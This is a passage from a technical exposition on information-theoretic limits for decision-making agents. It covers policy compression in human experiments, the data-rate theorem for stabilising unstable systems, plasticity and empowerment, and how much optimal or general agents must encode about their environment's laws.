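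At still higher penalties on information, the simulated agent drifts towards choosing all three actions equally often. This can't be optimal, because always taking the best-looking action also needs no information and earns 1 on average instead of 0. The drift probably occurs because the algorithm starts with equal probabilities and runs for a fixed number of rounds, and each round hardly changes them when the penalty is very high.

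### Tasks that compete for capacity

An agent with limited capacity and several goals may have to sacrifice one for another. Turner, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, begin with an agent on a line. If both its rewards lie to the right, it can collect them by always moving right, which takes no information about where it is. If one reward lies on each side, it has to change direction, which takes one bit. With less than one bit, it can get better at moving right only by getting worse at moving left.

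Turner and colleagues then place an agent at the centre of a 3 × 3 grid. A goal appears in one of two cells, and the agent's state includes the goal's location. There are six possible pairs of cells, up to symmetry, and the two goals are either equally likely or have probabilities of 70% and 30%. The agent compresses its state into a limited number of bits and acts on the compressed state. They measure distortion as the divergence of the agent's policy from the optimal one, and define the task's complexity as the fewest bits that allow zero distortion.

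Complexity is highest when the goals are in opposite corners, because they call for conflicting moves and each takes two steps. As capacity falls, the agent specialises only if one goal is closer or more frequent. Otherwise it hedges. With equally likely goals at opposite edges and very little capacity, it moves towards each with probability one half. That task needs only about one bit, but performance collapses below it, and the agent does worse there than with goals in neighbouring corners, a more complex task whose two halves have moves in common. The number of bits a task needs is therefore a poor guide to how badly an agent will do without them. (Nor must it grow with the number of states, according to a scaling result by Sarah Marzen and Simon DeDeo.)

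The agent hedges partly because of the choice of distortion measure. The divergence is infinite if the optimal policy ever takes an action that the agent never takes, so the agent can't abandon a goal completely, even though always going up on the first move would succeed as often as tossing a coin.

Turner and colleagues also prove that the reward lost is at most √D(R) / (√2 (1 − γ)²), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if D(R) is below 0.02. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss, the evidence that low capacity makes tasks compete comes from the grid simulations.

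### Do people compress their policies?

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) tested the theory on 200 people recruited online. On each trial, participants saw one of three images, pressed one of three keys, and learned whether they had earned a point. In most blocks, each image appeared 30 times. Here I(W;A), which Lai and Gershman call policy complexity, is the information that a participant's key presses carry about the images.

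Because the formula for the best policy includes p(a), it predicts that an agent with limited capacity will lean towards keys it presses often, even for images where those keys are wrong. A standard learning model predicts no such bias, because its choices depend only on the value of each key for the present image.

In the first task, one image appeared 60% of the time, so its correct key was the one people pressed most. When they made mistakes on the other two images, they chose this key more often than the other wrong key. The effect was small (0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations). People also earned more than when all images were equally common (0.34 standard deviations), although their policy complexity was about the same.

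In the second task, one key was right for all three images, and two of the images also had a second key that was just as good. Participants preferred the shared key on both of those images, by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. Their policy complexity was lower than in a block where each image had its own key, but only by 0.20 standard deviations. The theory allows a much larger drop, because always pressing the shared key would have earned every point with zero bits, while a perfect score in the other block required log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. However, participants had to learn by trial and error which keys worked.

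The third task cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Policy complexity and reward each fell by about half a standard deviation, and people pressed the common key more often on the one image where it was wrong. In all three tasks, people with more complex policies took longer to respond (correlations between 0.51 and 0.67), whereas the two rival models that Lai and Gershman fitted predict that they would respond faster.

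Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, separated the limit on bits from the limit on the number of actions. Their 75 participants saw six equally common images, each with its own key. Pressing the key for the image shown earned 1 point, pressing another image's key lost 0.18, and pressing a seventh, safe key always earned 0.2. By the test for blindness, an agent should always press the safe key if the penalty per bit is more than about half a point.

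Participants had half a second, one second or two seconds to respond. With more time they used more keys, had more complex policies and pressed the safe key less often. Using few keys explained only part of the gap between their reward and the best possible reward for their policy complexity. Thirteen people averaged 0.15 points or less, which is less than they would have earned by pressing only the safe key.

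### What a good fit leaves open

Every policy has a complexity, I(W;A), and an average reward, so it appears as a point on or below the best possible curve, whatever produced it. A point near the curve shows that a person earned nearly as much as anyone could with that amount of information, but not that their brain contains a channel of that capacity. A person's measured policy complexity is only a lower bound on their capacity, because someone who could use two bits may choose to use one.

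A fixed capacity, a penalty on information and a fixed target for reward can all lead to the same policy. Lai and Gershman found that policy complexity was similar across their three tasks and moderately consistent within each person, but they acknowledge that this could reflect either a fixed capacity or the effort people chose to make. Most of their participants also fell below the curve, which suggests other sources of error, possibly including inaccurate learning. When Liu and Gershman added noise to the values that simulated agents had learned, the agents performed badly in much the same way as the worst group of participants. If every action is equally common overall, p(a) drops out of the formula and the best policy is identical to that of the standard learning model.

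*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) presents the theory's equal application to people and machines as a strength, which follows from the theory referring only to information and its cost. This generality also makes it hard to infer a mechanism from behaviour, since very different mechanisms can process the same number of bits.

Economists call the price version rational inattention and have tested it directly. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found that people are more attentive when more is at stake, but not in the way a constant price per bit predicts. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* reports experiments in which people's mistakes responded less to incentives than they should under such a price. Caplin, Dean and Leahy point to another failed prediction, that all states are equally easy to tell apart. Mutual information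 depends only on probabilities, so under a constant price, telling 50 dots from 51 should be no harder than telling 5 from 95.

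## Keeping up with a changing system

An agent can accumulate information about a fixed state, but its readings of a changing state soon go out of date. Its ability to track a changing state therefore depends on how the rate R, the number of bits that reach it per step, compares with the rate at which new uncertainty arises.

### One bit for every doubling

Let X be a state that the agent wants to keep near zero, such as the tilt of a stick balanced on a palm. Each step multiplies the tilt by a, and the agent's action U corrects it:

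X(t+1) = aX(t) − U(t).

If |a| is above 1, the system is unstable, which means that small tilts grow. Suppose the agent knows only that X lies somewhere in an interval of length L. One step later the interval has length |a|L. The agent knows its own action, so the correction moves this interval without changing its length. R bits can pick out one of 2^R pieces, which leaves an interval of length |a|L/2^R. The uncertainty therefore shrinks only if

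R > log₂|a|.

This is the data-rate theorem, which Nair and Evans, and Tatikonda and Mitter, proved in several versions in the early 2000s. No code can work below the threshold, because in n steps the agent can receive at most 2^(nR) different message sequences, so at least one sequence covers starting states with a total length of L/2^(nR) or more. States that share a sequence get the same corrections, while the system stretches the gaps between them by a factor of |a|ⁿ. They end up covering a total length of at least L(|a|/2^R)ⁿ. If R is below log₂|a|, this length grows without limit, and no choice of corrections can keep all the states near zero. At exactly log₂|a|, the uncertainty stays at its starting size if nothing else disturbs the system.

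To keep up, the agent must take in more than one bit in the time an error takes to double. If the stick's tilt doubles every tenth of a second, balancing it takes more than 10 bits per second. An agent that gets only 5 bits per second can't keep up with a system whose errors double in less than a fifth of a second, even if it needs only coarse control. Touchette and Lloyd's minimum of 0.59 bits per step for the logistic map is an example of the same threshold.

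A linear system with many variables can be broken down into directions, combinations of variables that each step multiplies by a fixed factor λᵢ, called an eigenvalue. The threshold then adds up the unstable ones:

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over the directions with |λᵢ| > 1.

Equivalently, the critical rate depends only on the product of the unstable factors, as *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) states. Suppose a system has a thousand variables, with factors of 2 and 1.5 in two directions and 0.5 in the other 998. The critical rate is log₂(2 × 1.5), or about 1.58 bits per step, because the 998 stable directions settle without any information from the agent. An agent with little capacity can therefore keep up with a very large system if the product of its unstable factors is small, but it can fail to keep up with even one variable that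 grows fast enough.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the law. An agent that observes that X is exactly 10 but knows a only to within 0.1 can predict the next state only to within 1, so uncertainty about the law keeps adding uncertainty about the state. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that for nonlinear systems, holding the state at a point, keeping it within a region and recovering it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, although for linear systems they all lead to the same threshold.

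### Shocks, whole messages and lost messages

Suppose random shocks of size at most B also hit the system at every step. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) describe a controller that needs only the sign of X. If X lies between −C and C, the controller pushes it towards zero by aC/2, which leaves it within aC/2 + B of zero. With a = 1.5 and B = 1, C shrinks from 10 to 8.5, then to 7.4, and approaches B/(1 − a/2) = 4, the smallest bound that one bit per step can guarantee.

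If a is at least 1, an agent that must choose from the same list of messages at every step needs the smallest whole number of messages greater than a. When a = 1.5, it needs two messages, or one bit, although the threshold, log₂ 1.5, is only about 0.58 bits. When a = 2, it needs three, because two messages would only offset the doubling and leave no capacity to handle the shocks. Nair and Evans showed that an average rate close to log₂ a is enough if the number of messages can vary from step to step.

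Shocks with no maximum size cause a different difficulty, because one will eventually push the state far outside any range the messages were designed for. A fixed way of dividing up the range can't recover, however fine it is. Kostina and colleagues solve this with one bit per step for any a from 1 up to 2. Most of the bits give the sign of X, but at scheduled times the bit indicates whether X is still inside the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting while the sender tests larger and larger ranges until one contains the state.

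Tracking over an unreliable link can require more than a high average rate. Suppose a link reports X exactly but loses 30% of its reports at random, and a is 2. During k losses in a row, the squared error grows by a factor of 4^k, and the chance of such a run is 0.3^k. The product, 1.2^k, grows with k, so the average squared error grows without bound even though each report that arrives contains unlimited information. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, the relevant measure is "anytime capacity", which counts only bits whose chance of still being decoded wrongly falls fast enough over time.

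### The smallest steady error

Staying above the threshold keeps the error finite but doesn't determine its size. Suppose the agent only has to estimate a state that follows

X(t+1) = aX(t) + Z(t),

where the shocks Z are independent and follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance s². Let D be the average squared error of the estimate after each reading. By the next step, the old error has grown to a²D and the new shock has added s². A reading of R bits can reduce the variance of a Gaussian quantity by a factor of at most 2^(2R). In a steady state, therefore,

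D = (a²D + s²)/2^(2R), which gives D = s²/(2^(2R) − a²).

*Zero-Delay Rate Distortion via Filtering for Vector-Valued Gaussian Sources* (2018) gives the same relation in the form R = ½ log₂(a² + s²/D), which is the rate-distortion function for an agent that must estimate each state as it arrives. Here are the errors for s² = 1:

| Bits per step, R | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
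| 0 | 1.33 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 1 | unbounded |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | unbounded |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.083 |

In a stable system (|a| < 1), the effects of old shocks fade, so an agent that gets no information and always guesses zero has a bounded error of s²/(1 − a²), which is 1.33 for a = 0.5. *The Dispersion of the Gauss-Markov Source* (2018) notes that this error grows without limit when |a| ≥ 1. With a = 2, the agent cannot keep its error bounded until R exceeds one bit, but at 1.5 bits the error is down to 0.25. At two bits, the three systems are almost equally easy to track, because most of the remaining error comes from the latest shock.

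The formula also applies to control. An agent that cancels its whole estimate at every step keeps the variance of X at a²D + s². When a = 2, this variance is 2 at 1.5 bits and 1.33 at two bits.

The formula assumes a known linear law, Gaussian shocks, squared-error loss, a sensor that could in principle measure X exactly, and a memory that retains the previous estimate perfectly. It also assumes that the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian at every step, which a real code with whole messages doesn't achieve, so the result is a lower limit on the error. For stable Gaussian states, *Stationarity in the Realizations of the Causal Rate-Distortion Function* (2018) reports that a known scheme without delay needs at most about 1.245 bits per step more than the limit. For a = 0.5, that scheme could reach an error of 0.063 with about 3.2 bits per step instead of two.

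An observer who can wait and reconstruct the path afterwards needs slightly fewer bits than an agent that must keep up. For a = 2, reaching an error of 0.083 takes 1.79 bits per step with hindsight and 2 without it. But waiting doesn't remove the threshold. *Source coding and channel requirements for unstable processes* shows that even with hindsight, the rate for an unstable process includes a term log₂|a| that the rate for its stable counterpart lacks.

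A noisy sensor leaves a minimum error that no increase in rate can remove. If every reading of the a = 2 system has an independent error with variance 1, the best estimate from all the readings has an error of 0.81. At two bits per step, the corresponding formula in *The CEO problem with inter-block memory* (2019) gives an error of 1.09, compared with 0.083 for a perfect sensor.

### What the sensor supplies and what memory supplies

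In the Gaussian formula, R limits only the sensor. Fox and Tishby (2012), in *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs*, limit the memory as well. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that sees only part of a changing state. In a passive one, actions have costs but don't affect the state, as when someone bets on a horse race.) At each step the agent forms a new memory M(t) from the old memory M(t−1) and the new observation O(t). The channel from the old memory carries at most R_M bits per step and the channel from the sensor at most R_S. Averaged over time, this gives three constraints:

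I(M(t−1), O(t); M(t)) ≤ R_M + R_S,
I(M(t−1); M(t) | O(t)) ≤ R_M,
I(O(t); M(t) | M(t−1)) ≤ R_S.

The agent has to get information found only in its old memory through the memory channel, and information found only in the observation through the sensor. It can get information found in both by either route, so it can choose whether to remember it or look again.

Suppose the state is a single bit that flips with probability 10% at each step, and the sensor can show it exactly. The agent needs one bit of information per step to know the present state. The previous value supplies 0.53 bits. Only the sensor can supply the other 0.47, which concern whether the state has just flipped. An agent with R_S = 1 and no memory meets the constraints, and so does one with R_S = 0.47 and R_M = 0.53. Between these extremes, each bit of memory replaces one bit of sensing. Memory could replace sensing completely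 after the first look if the state never flipped, but it would be useless if the state were a new coin toss at every step.

Memory replaces sensor bits at a similar rate when the state is Gaussian and changes slowly, with a = 0.9 and s² = 1. An agent with perfect memory that receives one bit per step from its sensor has an error of 0.31. An agent without memory has an error of 1.32 with the same one bit, and would need 2.03 bits per step to reduce the error to 0.31, so the first agent's memory supplies the other 1.03 bits.

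When a sensor is noisy, memory can reduce errors that more bandwidth for the current reading can't. If the sensor misreads a constant bit 20% of the time, an agent that uses only the current reading is wrong 20% of the time, even if it takes in that reading perfectly. An agent that remembers the previous two readings and takes the majority of all three is wrong only about 10% of the time. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one with it, but that an agent that sees the full state at every step needs no memory.

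Dividing capacity well between the two channels is hard. Storing a fact and reserving capacity to keep it later are each of little use without the other. Fox and Tishby show that the planning problem therefore has many local optima, and their algorithm is guaranteed only to find one of them, not necessarily the best. Fox adds that the best policy may be periodic, with the agent doing different things at alternate steps. The agent then needs a clock, and reading it may also use capacity.

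### Influence in both directions

Fox and Tishby's bettor can't affect the race, but most agents affect what they see next. For these agents, the mutual information between everything they do and everything they see reflects both how their observations influence their actions and how their actions influence their observations. If someone with closed eyes tosses a coin to decide whether a lamp should be on or off, each toss produces one bit of mutual information between the switch and the lamp, even though the person never responds to the lamp.

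Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two. For sequences X₁…Xₙ and Y₁…Yₙ it is

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁…X_t ; Y_t | Y₁…Y_(t−1)).

Each term is the amount by which the X's so far help to predict the next Y, beyond what the earlier Y's already reveal. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, apply it to an agent and an environment that take turns, with the action first in each step. Empowerment, a term from earlier work on how much an agent can control, is the directed information from actions to observations. Plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions:

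Empowerment = Σ I(A₁…A_t ; O_t | O₁…O_(t−1)),
Plasticity = Σ I(O₁…O_(t−1) ; A_t | A₁…A_(t−1)).

Written out as entropies, the terms in these sums add up to the ordinary mutual information between the two whole sequences:

Plasticity + Empowerment = I(A₁…Aₙ ; O₁…Oₙ).

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, so over n steps the sum of plasticity and empowerment is at most the smaller of n log₂|𝒜| and n log₂|𝒪|, where |𝒜| and |𝒪| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. With two of each and 100 steps, the limit is 100 bits. The person with the lamp reaches this limit with empowerment alone. An agent that watches a series of coin tosses and always repeats the last one has 99 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

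Abel and colleagues extend the result to periods that begin partway through an agent's life. (They give the length of a period from step a to step b as b − a, which is one step too few and would make the bound zero for a single step.) They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The mouse can learn the most in the leftmost room, where a coin toss controls the light and the lever does nothing. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can learn nothing new from the light. The rooms in between mix the two.

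### What the shared bound means for an agent that tracks

The data-rate theorem sets a minimum for plasticity, because information can help stabilise a system only if it affects the agent's actions. An agent that stabilises a system with a = 1.5 must therefore have a plasticity of at least 0.58 bits per step. If it has only two actions, the shared bound leaves at most 0.42 bits per step for empowerment. With 1,024 actions and as many observations, the bound is 10 bits per step, which leaves more than nine for empowerment. So the trade-off matters only for agents whose senses or actions are barely adequate for the system they have to track.

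An agent with low empowerment in this sense can also have complete control. If an agent follows a fixed rule without randomness, its past observations determine its actions, so the actions add nothing to a prediction based on those observations and its empowerment is zero. The controller that keeps X within 4 of zero by reading its sign also has zero empowerment, although X would diverge without it. The older definition of empowerment avoids this result by taking the maximum over all the ways an agent could act, but the shared bound applies to a particular agent in a particular environment.

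Abel and colleagues point out that plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment, because the agent's own past actions determine everything it sees there. A driver on a fixed, empty road therefore has zero plasticity, even though they respond to every bend.

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) presents a method for finding the policy with the most plasticity over time. In an environment with two states and two actions, that policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero bits of empowerment. This is weaker evidence of a conflict between the two than it may seem, because Lucas and Precup also prove that at least one policy without randomness always attains the maximum plasticity, and any policy without randomness has zero empowerment by definition.

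The bound covers a single period, so an agent can also switch between watching and acting from one period to the next. The mouse could spend an hour watching the light on the left and the next hour working the lever on the right. High plasticity also doesn't show that an agent tracks anything useful, because it includes every bit that passes from observation to action, even sensor noise. In another of Lucas and Precup's tests, an agent on a grid can enter a room where its moves work reliably or a room where every move puts it in a random place. The agent that maximises plasticity goes to the random room, where its actions depend on what it sees but don't affect where it goes next.

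## How much an optimal policy must encode about the environment's laws

The data-rate theorem assumes that the agent already knows the environment law. The theorem of Harwood and colleagues gives the amount of information about the law that the best policy carries. For an agent that sees which of n states it is in and has a fixed choice of one of m actions in each, with every law equally likely and a reward that depends only on the state,

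I(law; best policy) = n log₂ m.

With ten states and four actions there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 policies, so learning which one is best gives 20 bits about the law. The figure is the same for any reward function that isn't constant, even one that pays in only one of the ten states. It is also the same whether the agent maximises discounted reward, total reward over a fixed number of steps, or the long-run average. (If only one step counts, the agent must have some chance of starting in every state, because a wrong action in a state that never occurs costs nothing.)

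### Why every policy gets an equal share of the laws

The smallest interesting case has two buttons and two states, one that gives a point and one that gives nothing. A law consists of four numbers, which are the chances that each button leads to the rewarding state from each state. The best policy is to press the button with the higher chance in the current state. Suppose the left button has a chance of 0.9 and the right button 0.4 in the rewarding state, while the left has 0.3 and the right 0.6 in the other state. The best policy is then to press left in the rewarding state and right in the other.

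Swapping the effects of the two buttons in the non-paying state gives a new law, under which the best policy is to press left in both states. The same swap pairs every law under which the first policy is best with a law under which the second is best, so under a uniform prior the two policies are equally likely to be best. Other swaps show the same for the remaining policies. Each of the four is therefore best with probability one quarter, and learning which one is best gives 2 bits.

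The general proof uses the same swap for any two policies, exchanging the effects of their actions in every state where the policies differ. The second policy then does exactly as well under the new law as the first did under the old one.

Harwood and colleagues also have to show that two policies almost never tie in reward. The difference in reward between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. To show that the difference is not zero everywhere, they construct a law under which the two policies earn different rewards. Under this law, every action leads to a random state, except that in one state the first policy's action leads straight to the highest reward.

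Almost every law has exactly one best policy, so the law determines the policy. The mutual information between them is then the entropy of the best policy, which is log₂ mⁿ if all mⁿ policies are equally likely to be best.

The assumption that reward depends only on the state can't simply be dropped. If an agent earns a point for pressing the left button, whatever happens next, always pressing left is the best policy under every law, so that policy carries no information about which law holds.

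### How many laws a small design can suit

Two consequences follow from the equal shares by simple arithmetic. First, suppose an agent's design can express only 2^K different policies, whether because its program is short, its memory is small or its sensor is coarse. Each policy is best under a share 1/mⁿ of the laws, so the design contains the best policy under at most a share

2^K / mⁿ

of them. With ten states and four actions, a design with 256 policies includes the best one under at most one law in 4,096. If the agent's sensor sorts the ten states into only three groups, it can express 4³ = 64 policies, and the share is one in 16,384. An agent that takes the same action in every state has four policies, which suit one law in 262,144. With 1,000 states, there are fewer than 2^1900 programs shorter than 1,900 bits, so designs of that size are optimal under fewer than one law in 2^100.

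Second, even the best policy reveals little about the environment's laws. In the example with ten states, there are 40 combinations of state and action, and each needs nine numbers to fix the probabilities of the next state. The policy's 20 bits, spread over those 360 numbers, give an average of one eighteenth of a bit each. The policy shows which action is best in each state but not by how much, and someone who knew only the policy could not predict the next state.

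### What changes if good enough will do

The counting bound assumes that the agent must choose optimally in every state. Suppose instead that a design may choose wrongly in one of the ten states. Each of its policies is then acceptable whenever the best policy is either that policy or one of the 30 that differ from it in a single state. For a design with 256 policies, the upper limit rises from 1/4,096 to 31/4,096 of laws, which is still only 0.8%. This calculation limits the number of mistakes but doesn't measure how serious they are.

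Under a uniform prior, mistakes lose very little reward when there are many states. Suppose there are 1,000 states and half of them give one point. Under a typical law, each action can lead to any of the 1,000 states, with small, irregular probabilities. The irregularities average out, so the chance that an action leads to a rewarded state is nearly always close to one half, with a standard deviation of 0.016. With four actions, the best policy earns about 0.516 points per step and encodes 2,000 bits about the law. An agent that always takes the same action needs no knowledge of the law or the state, and it earns about 0.5 points per step, or about 97% of the best policy's reward. With ten states the gap is wider, at roughly 0.66 against 0.5.

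Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must carry. They also leave open the cases of random policies, policies with memory and agents that see only part of the state. A general answer for nearly optimal policies can't depend on n and m alone, because in the example world with 1,000 states, zero bits are enough if a loss of 0.02 points per step is tolerable.

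Structure in the law also reduces the number of bits. The requirement is exactly n log₂ m bits for any prior that stays the same when actions swap their effects within a state, and at most that for every other prior. Real environments rarely have that symmetry. A steering wheel turns a car the same way on every street, so a driver who has learned it on one street knows it on the others. In the extreme case, each of four actions has the same effect in all ten states. One action is then best everywhere, and the best policy carries at most 2 bits about the law instead of 20. A design that can express only the four constant policies then includes the best policy under every law, whereas without this structure it does so for only one law in 262,144.

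### Agents that can pursue many goals

A policy for a single reward only has to rank the actions in each state. An agent that can pursue many goals has to rank many more prospects, so its choices reveal much more about the environment. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that an agent that performs well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. A later version of the paper, *General agents contain world models*, gives the full proof.

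The environment has finitely many states and a law that doesn't change. The agent can see the current state exactly and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of conditions, each to be met now, at the next step or eventually, and its depth is the number of conditions. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

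The proof extracts a transition probability by giving the agent a choice. Suppose we want to know p, the probability that pressing a button in the hall opens a door. The agent has to go to the hall and press the button 100 times, with no time limit. Its first move must commit it to predicting either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. If p is 0.3, an agent that always picks the likelier option chooses "more than r" for every r up to 29 and "at most r" from 30 on. An observer can infer from that switch alone that p lies between 0.296 and 0.306. With only ten presses, the agent would switch at r = 3, which places p between 0.26 and 0.36.

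An imperfect agent gives a blurrier answer. At r = 30 the two options have chances of 0.55 and 0.45, so an agent with δ = 0.2 may choose either. Longer goals make up for this, because the theorem guarantees an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 100 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,000. For any fixed δ below 1, even an agent that usually fails where the best agent would succeed has to encode the law accurately if its goals are deep enough. But when p is small, the bound on the error can be much larger than p itself, so the agent needn't know whether a rare transition happens once in a thousand times or never.

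No such guarantee holds for an agent that cares only about the next state. Its choices show which action is more likely to reach a target, but this is compatible with any value of p, because the other actions might be just as likely to reach it. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Harwood and colleagues, which gives n log₂ m bits even for a single step, because knowing that one probability is higher than another is information even if it doesn't narrow the range of either.

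*General agents contain world models* also reports experiments in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, where agents learned from records of random behaviour. With more data, the agents achieved longer goals, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly as 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The method therefore seems to need good performance only on average, at least in a world this small.

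In the world with ten states and four actions, suppose an agent's choices reveal each of the 360 numbers to within 0.01. Under the uniform prior, the laws compatible with any one such policy then make up at most a share 2^(−1293) of all laws, so the policy carries at least 1,293 bits of information about them, far more than 20. By the counting bound, a design that can express only 2^1000 policies can reveal the numbers this accurately under at most one law in 2^293. However, to guarantee this accuracy with δ = 0.1, the theorem requires goals of depth about 5,600, which few agents have any use for.

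### How unusual are the goals?

Harwood and colleagues object that this class of goals "feels unnatural", because stating the goals requires a temporal logic and the agent must do well at all of them. Requiring an agent to maximise a single reward is more usual. Richens and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. Their proof uses only n fairly simple goals, and they expect that many other sets of tasks would also work.

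Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, cuts the requirement further, to goals with only two alternatives. In the original proof, each option is a long list of alternatives, one for every order in which the door might open r times, and the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. In Cifuentes's version, the agent might choose between "the door opens on the first press" and "the door stays shut for k presses in a row". If p is 0.2, the second is likelier for k up to 7, since 0.8⁷ is 0.21, and the first is likelier from k = 8. An agent that switches at k = 8 reveals that p lies between 0.188 and 0.204. For agents that don't choose at random, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

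These simpler goals are unusual in a different way, because they can require the agent to choose between two outcomes that will almost certainly not happen. To determine p more precisely, the agent has to compare longer runs, such as 14 openings in a row and 100 failures in a row. When p is 0.2, each has a chance of less than one in a billion. The definition of a good agent is relative, so the agent must still choose well between them. Training on ordinary tasks would hardly ever correct a mistake in this choice. With the original goals, the better option always has a chance of at least one half.

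Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin for its first move has at least half the best possible chance of success, so at δ = 1/2 it would qualify without revealing anything.

The extension to agents that see only part of the state has an odd result. If all states look identical, the agent never learns where it is, but it can still press the button in the hall 100 times by moving at random for long enough, because the goal has no deadline. It only has to choose the right first move, which depends on whether the door is more likely to open at most r times or more than r times. Nothing this agent does depends on the state, yet its policy encodes the law as accurately as the length of its goals requires. It can also achieve a goal without ever learning that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if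 the agent were penalized for delay, and that it does fail if goals refer to what the agent observes. An agent with goals of that kind doesn't need to know the law when all states look identical.

The theorem shows that a model can be recovered from the policy, which is more than Conant and Ashby's function from states to actions guarantees, but it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. It also doesn't cover everything an agent might need to know. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that agents that keep doing well when their environment shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of it. For example, a barometer's reading and the weather change together, and the same table of probabilities may describe them whichever one causes the other. That table is enough for an agent whose environment stays the same, but if someone jams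 the barometer's needle, an agent that has to cope must also know that the needle doesn't cause the weather.

### Regulation on a single run

These theorems need a prior over laws or an agent that answers many questions. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) tries to infer from a single run in one world what a regulator encodes about that world. The world W and the regulator R are deterministic computer programs that interact for a fixed number of steps and produce a string of measurements. Ruffini measures the string's disorder by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. K is very low for a thousand zeros and almost always about 1,000 for a thousand coin tosses.

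Ruffini compares the run with a second one in which the regulator is switched off:

Δ = K(measurements with the regulator off) − K(measurements with it on).

The regulator succeeds if Δ is positive. As with entropy, this rewards regularity and not accuracy. What the regulator shares with the world is their algorithmic mutual information,

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately.

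The argument that success requires shared information has three steps. An observer who sees the measurements x considers every pair of programs that could have produced them, and gives each pair a prior weight of 2^(−K(W,R)), so that every additional bit of description halves it. Under this kind of prior, the string x has a total probability of about 2^(−K(x)), so the pair's probability given x is about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)). Next, K(W,R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R) by definition. Finally, W can print the measurements of the unregulated run by itself, so K(W) can't be much less than their complexity. Together these give

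P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ − K(R)) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language. If switching on the regulator saves 100 bits and the regulator shares only 20 bits with the world, that explanation has a probability of at most C · 2^(−80).

Ruffini concludes that a regulator with a large Δ almost certainly shares a lot of information with its world. But the inequality limits the probability of each pair of regulator and world separately, and there may be exponentially many pairs. Consider a music box that plays a stored random tune of 1,000 bits unless someone holds down its mute button. A regulator that always holds the button reduces the output to silence, so Δ is nearly 1,000 bits, though the regulator has no information about the tune. Each such box has a weight of around 2^(−1000), but there are 2^1000 possible tunes, so the boxes' combined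 share of the probability doesn't shrink as the tunes get longer. A large Δ therefore makes any single pair with little shared information improbable, but such pairs need not be improbable as a group.

### What a short program can share with its world

The mute button shows that small agents can bring order to complicated worlds, which Ruffini's broader conclusion would almost never allow. A regulator can't share more information with its world than it contains, so M(W:R) is at most about K(R). If the conclusion were true, a regulator with a 30-bit program could therefore almost never achieve a Δ much above 30.

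The stronger form of the inequality, which keeps the K(R) term, gives a more accurate picture. Since M(W:R) − K(R) is never much above zero, every pair has a probability of at most about C · 2^(−Δ), however much its two programs share. This penalty of Δ bits comes from the world alone, because a world with complicated unregulated behaviour needs a long description. For a given world, the regulator adds a penalty of K(R) − M(W:R), the number of bits needed to describe it to someone who already has the world's program. This added penalty is zero if the regulator can be worked out from the world, and small if the regulator is short. A 30-bit regulator that shares no information with its world adds at most 30 bits, whether Δ is 100 or a million.

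M(W:R) also doesn't separate knowledge of the environment's laws from knowledge of particular facts, whereas the other theorems do. The program W contains both the law and every particular fact the world stores, so a regulator that has memorised one tune may share as many bits with a music box as a regulator that encodes how music boxes work.

Δ is also hard to measure, because no program can compute K in general. Ruffini suggests using the output length of an ordinary file compressor instead. But a compressor can miss regularity. If the unregulated measurements come from a short program that generates random-looking digits, the estimated Δ will be large even though the true Δ is small. The constant C can also be large enough to make the bound useless for small values of Δ.

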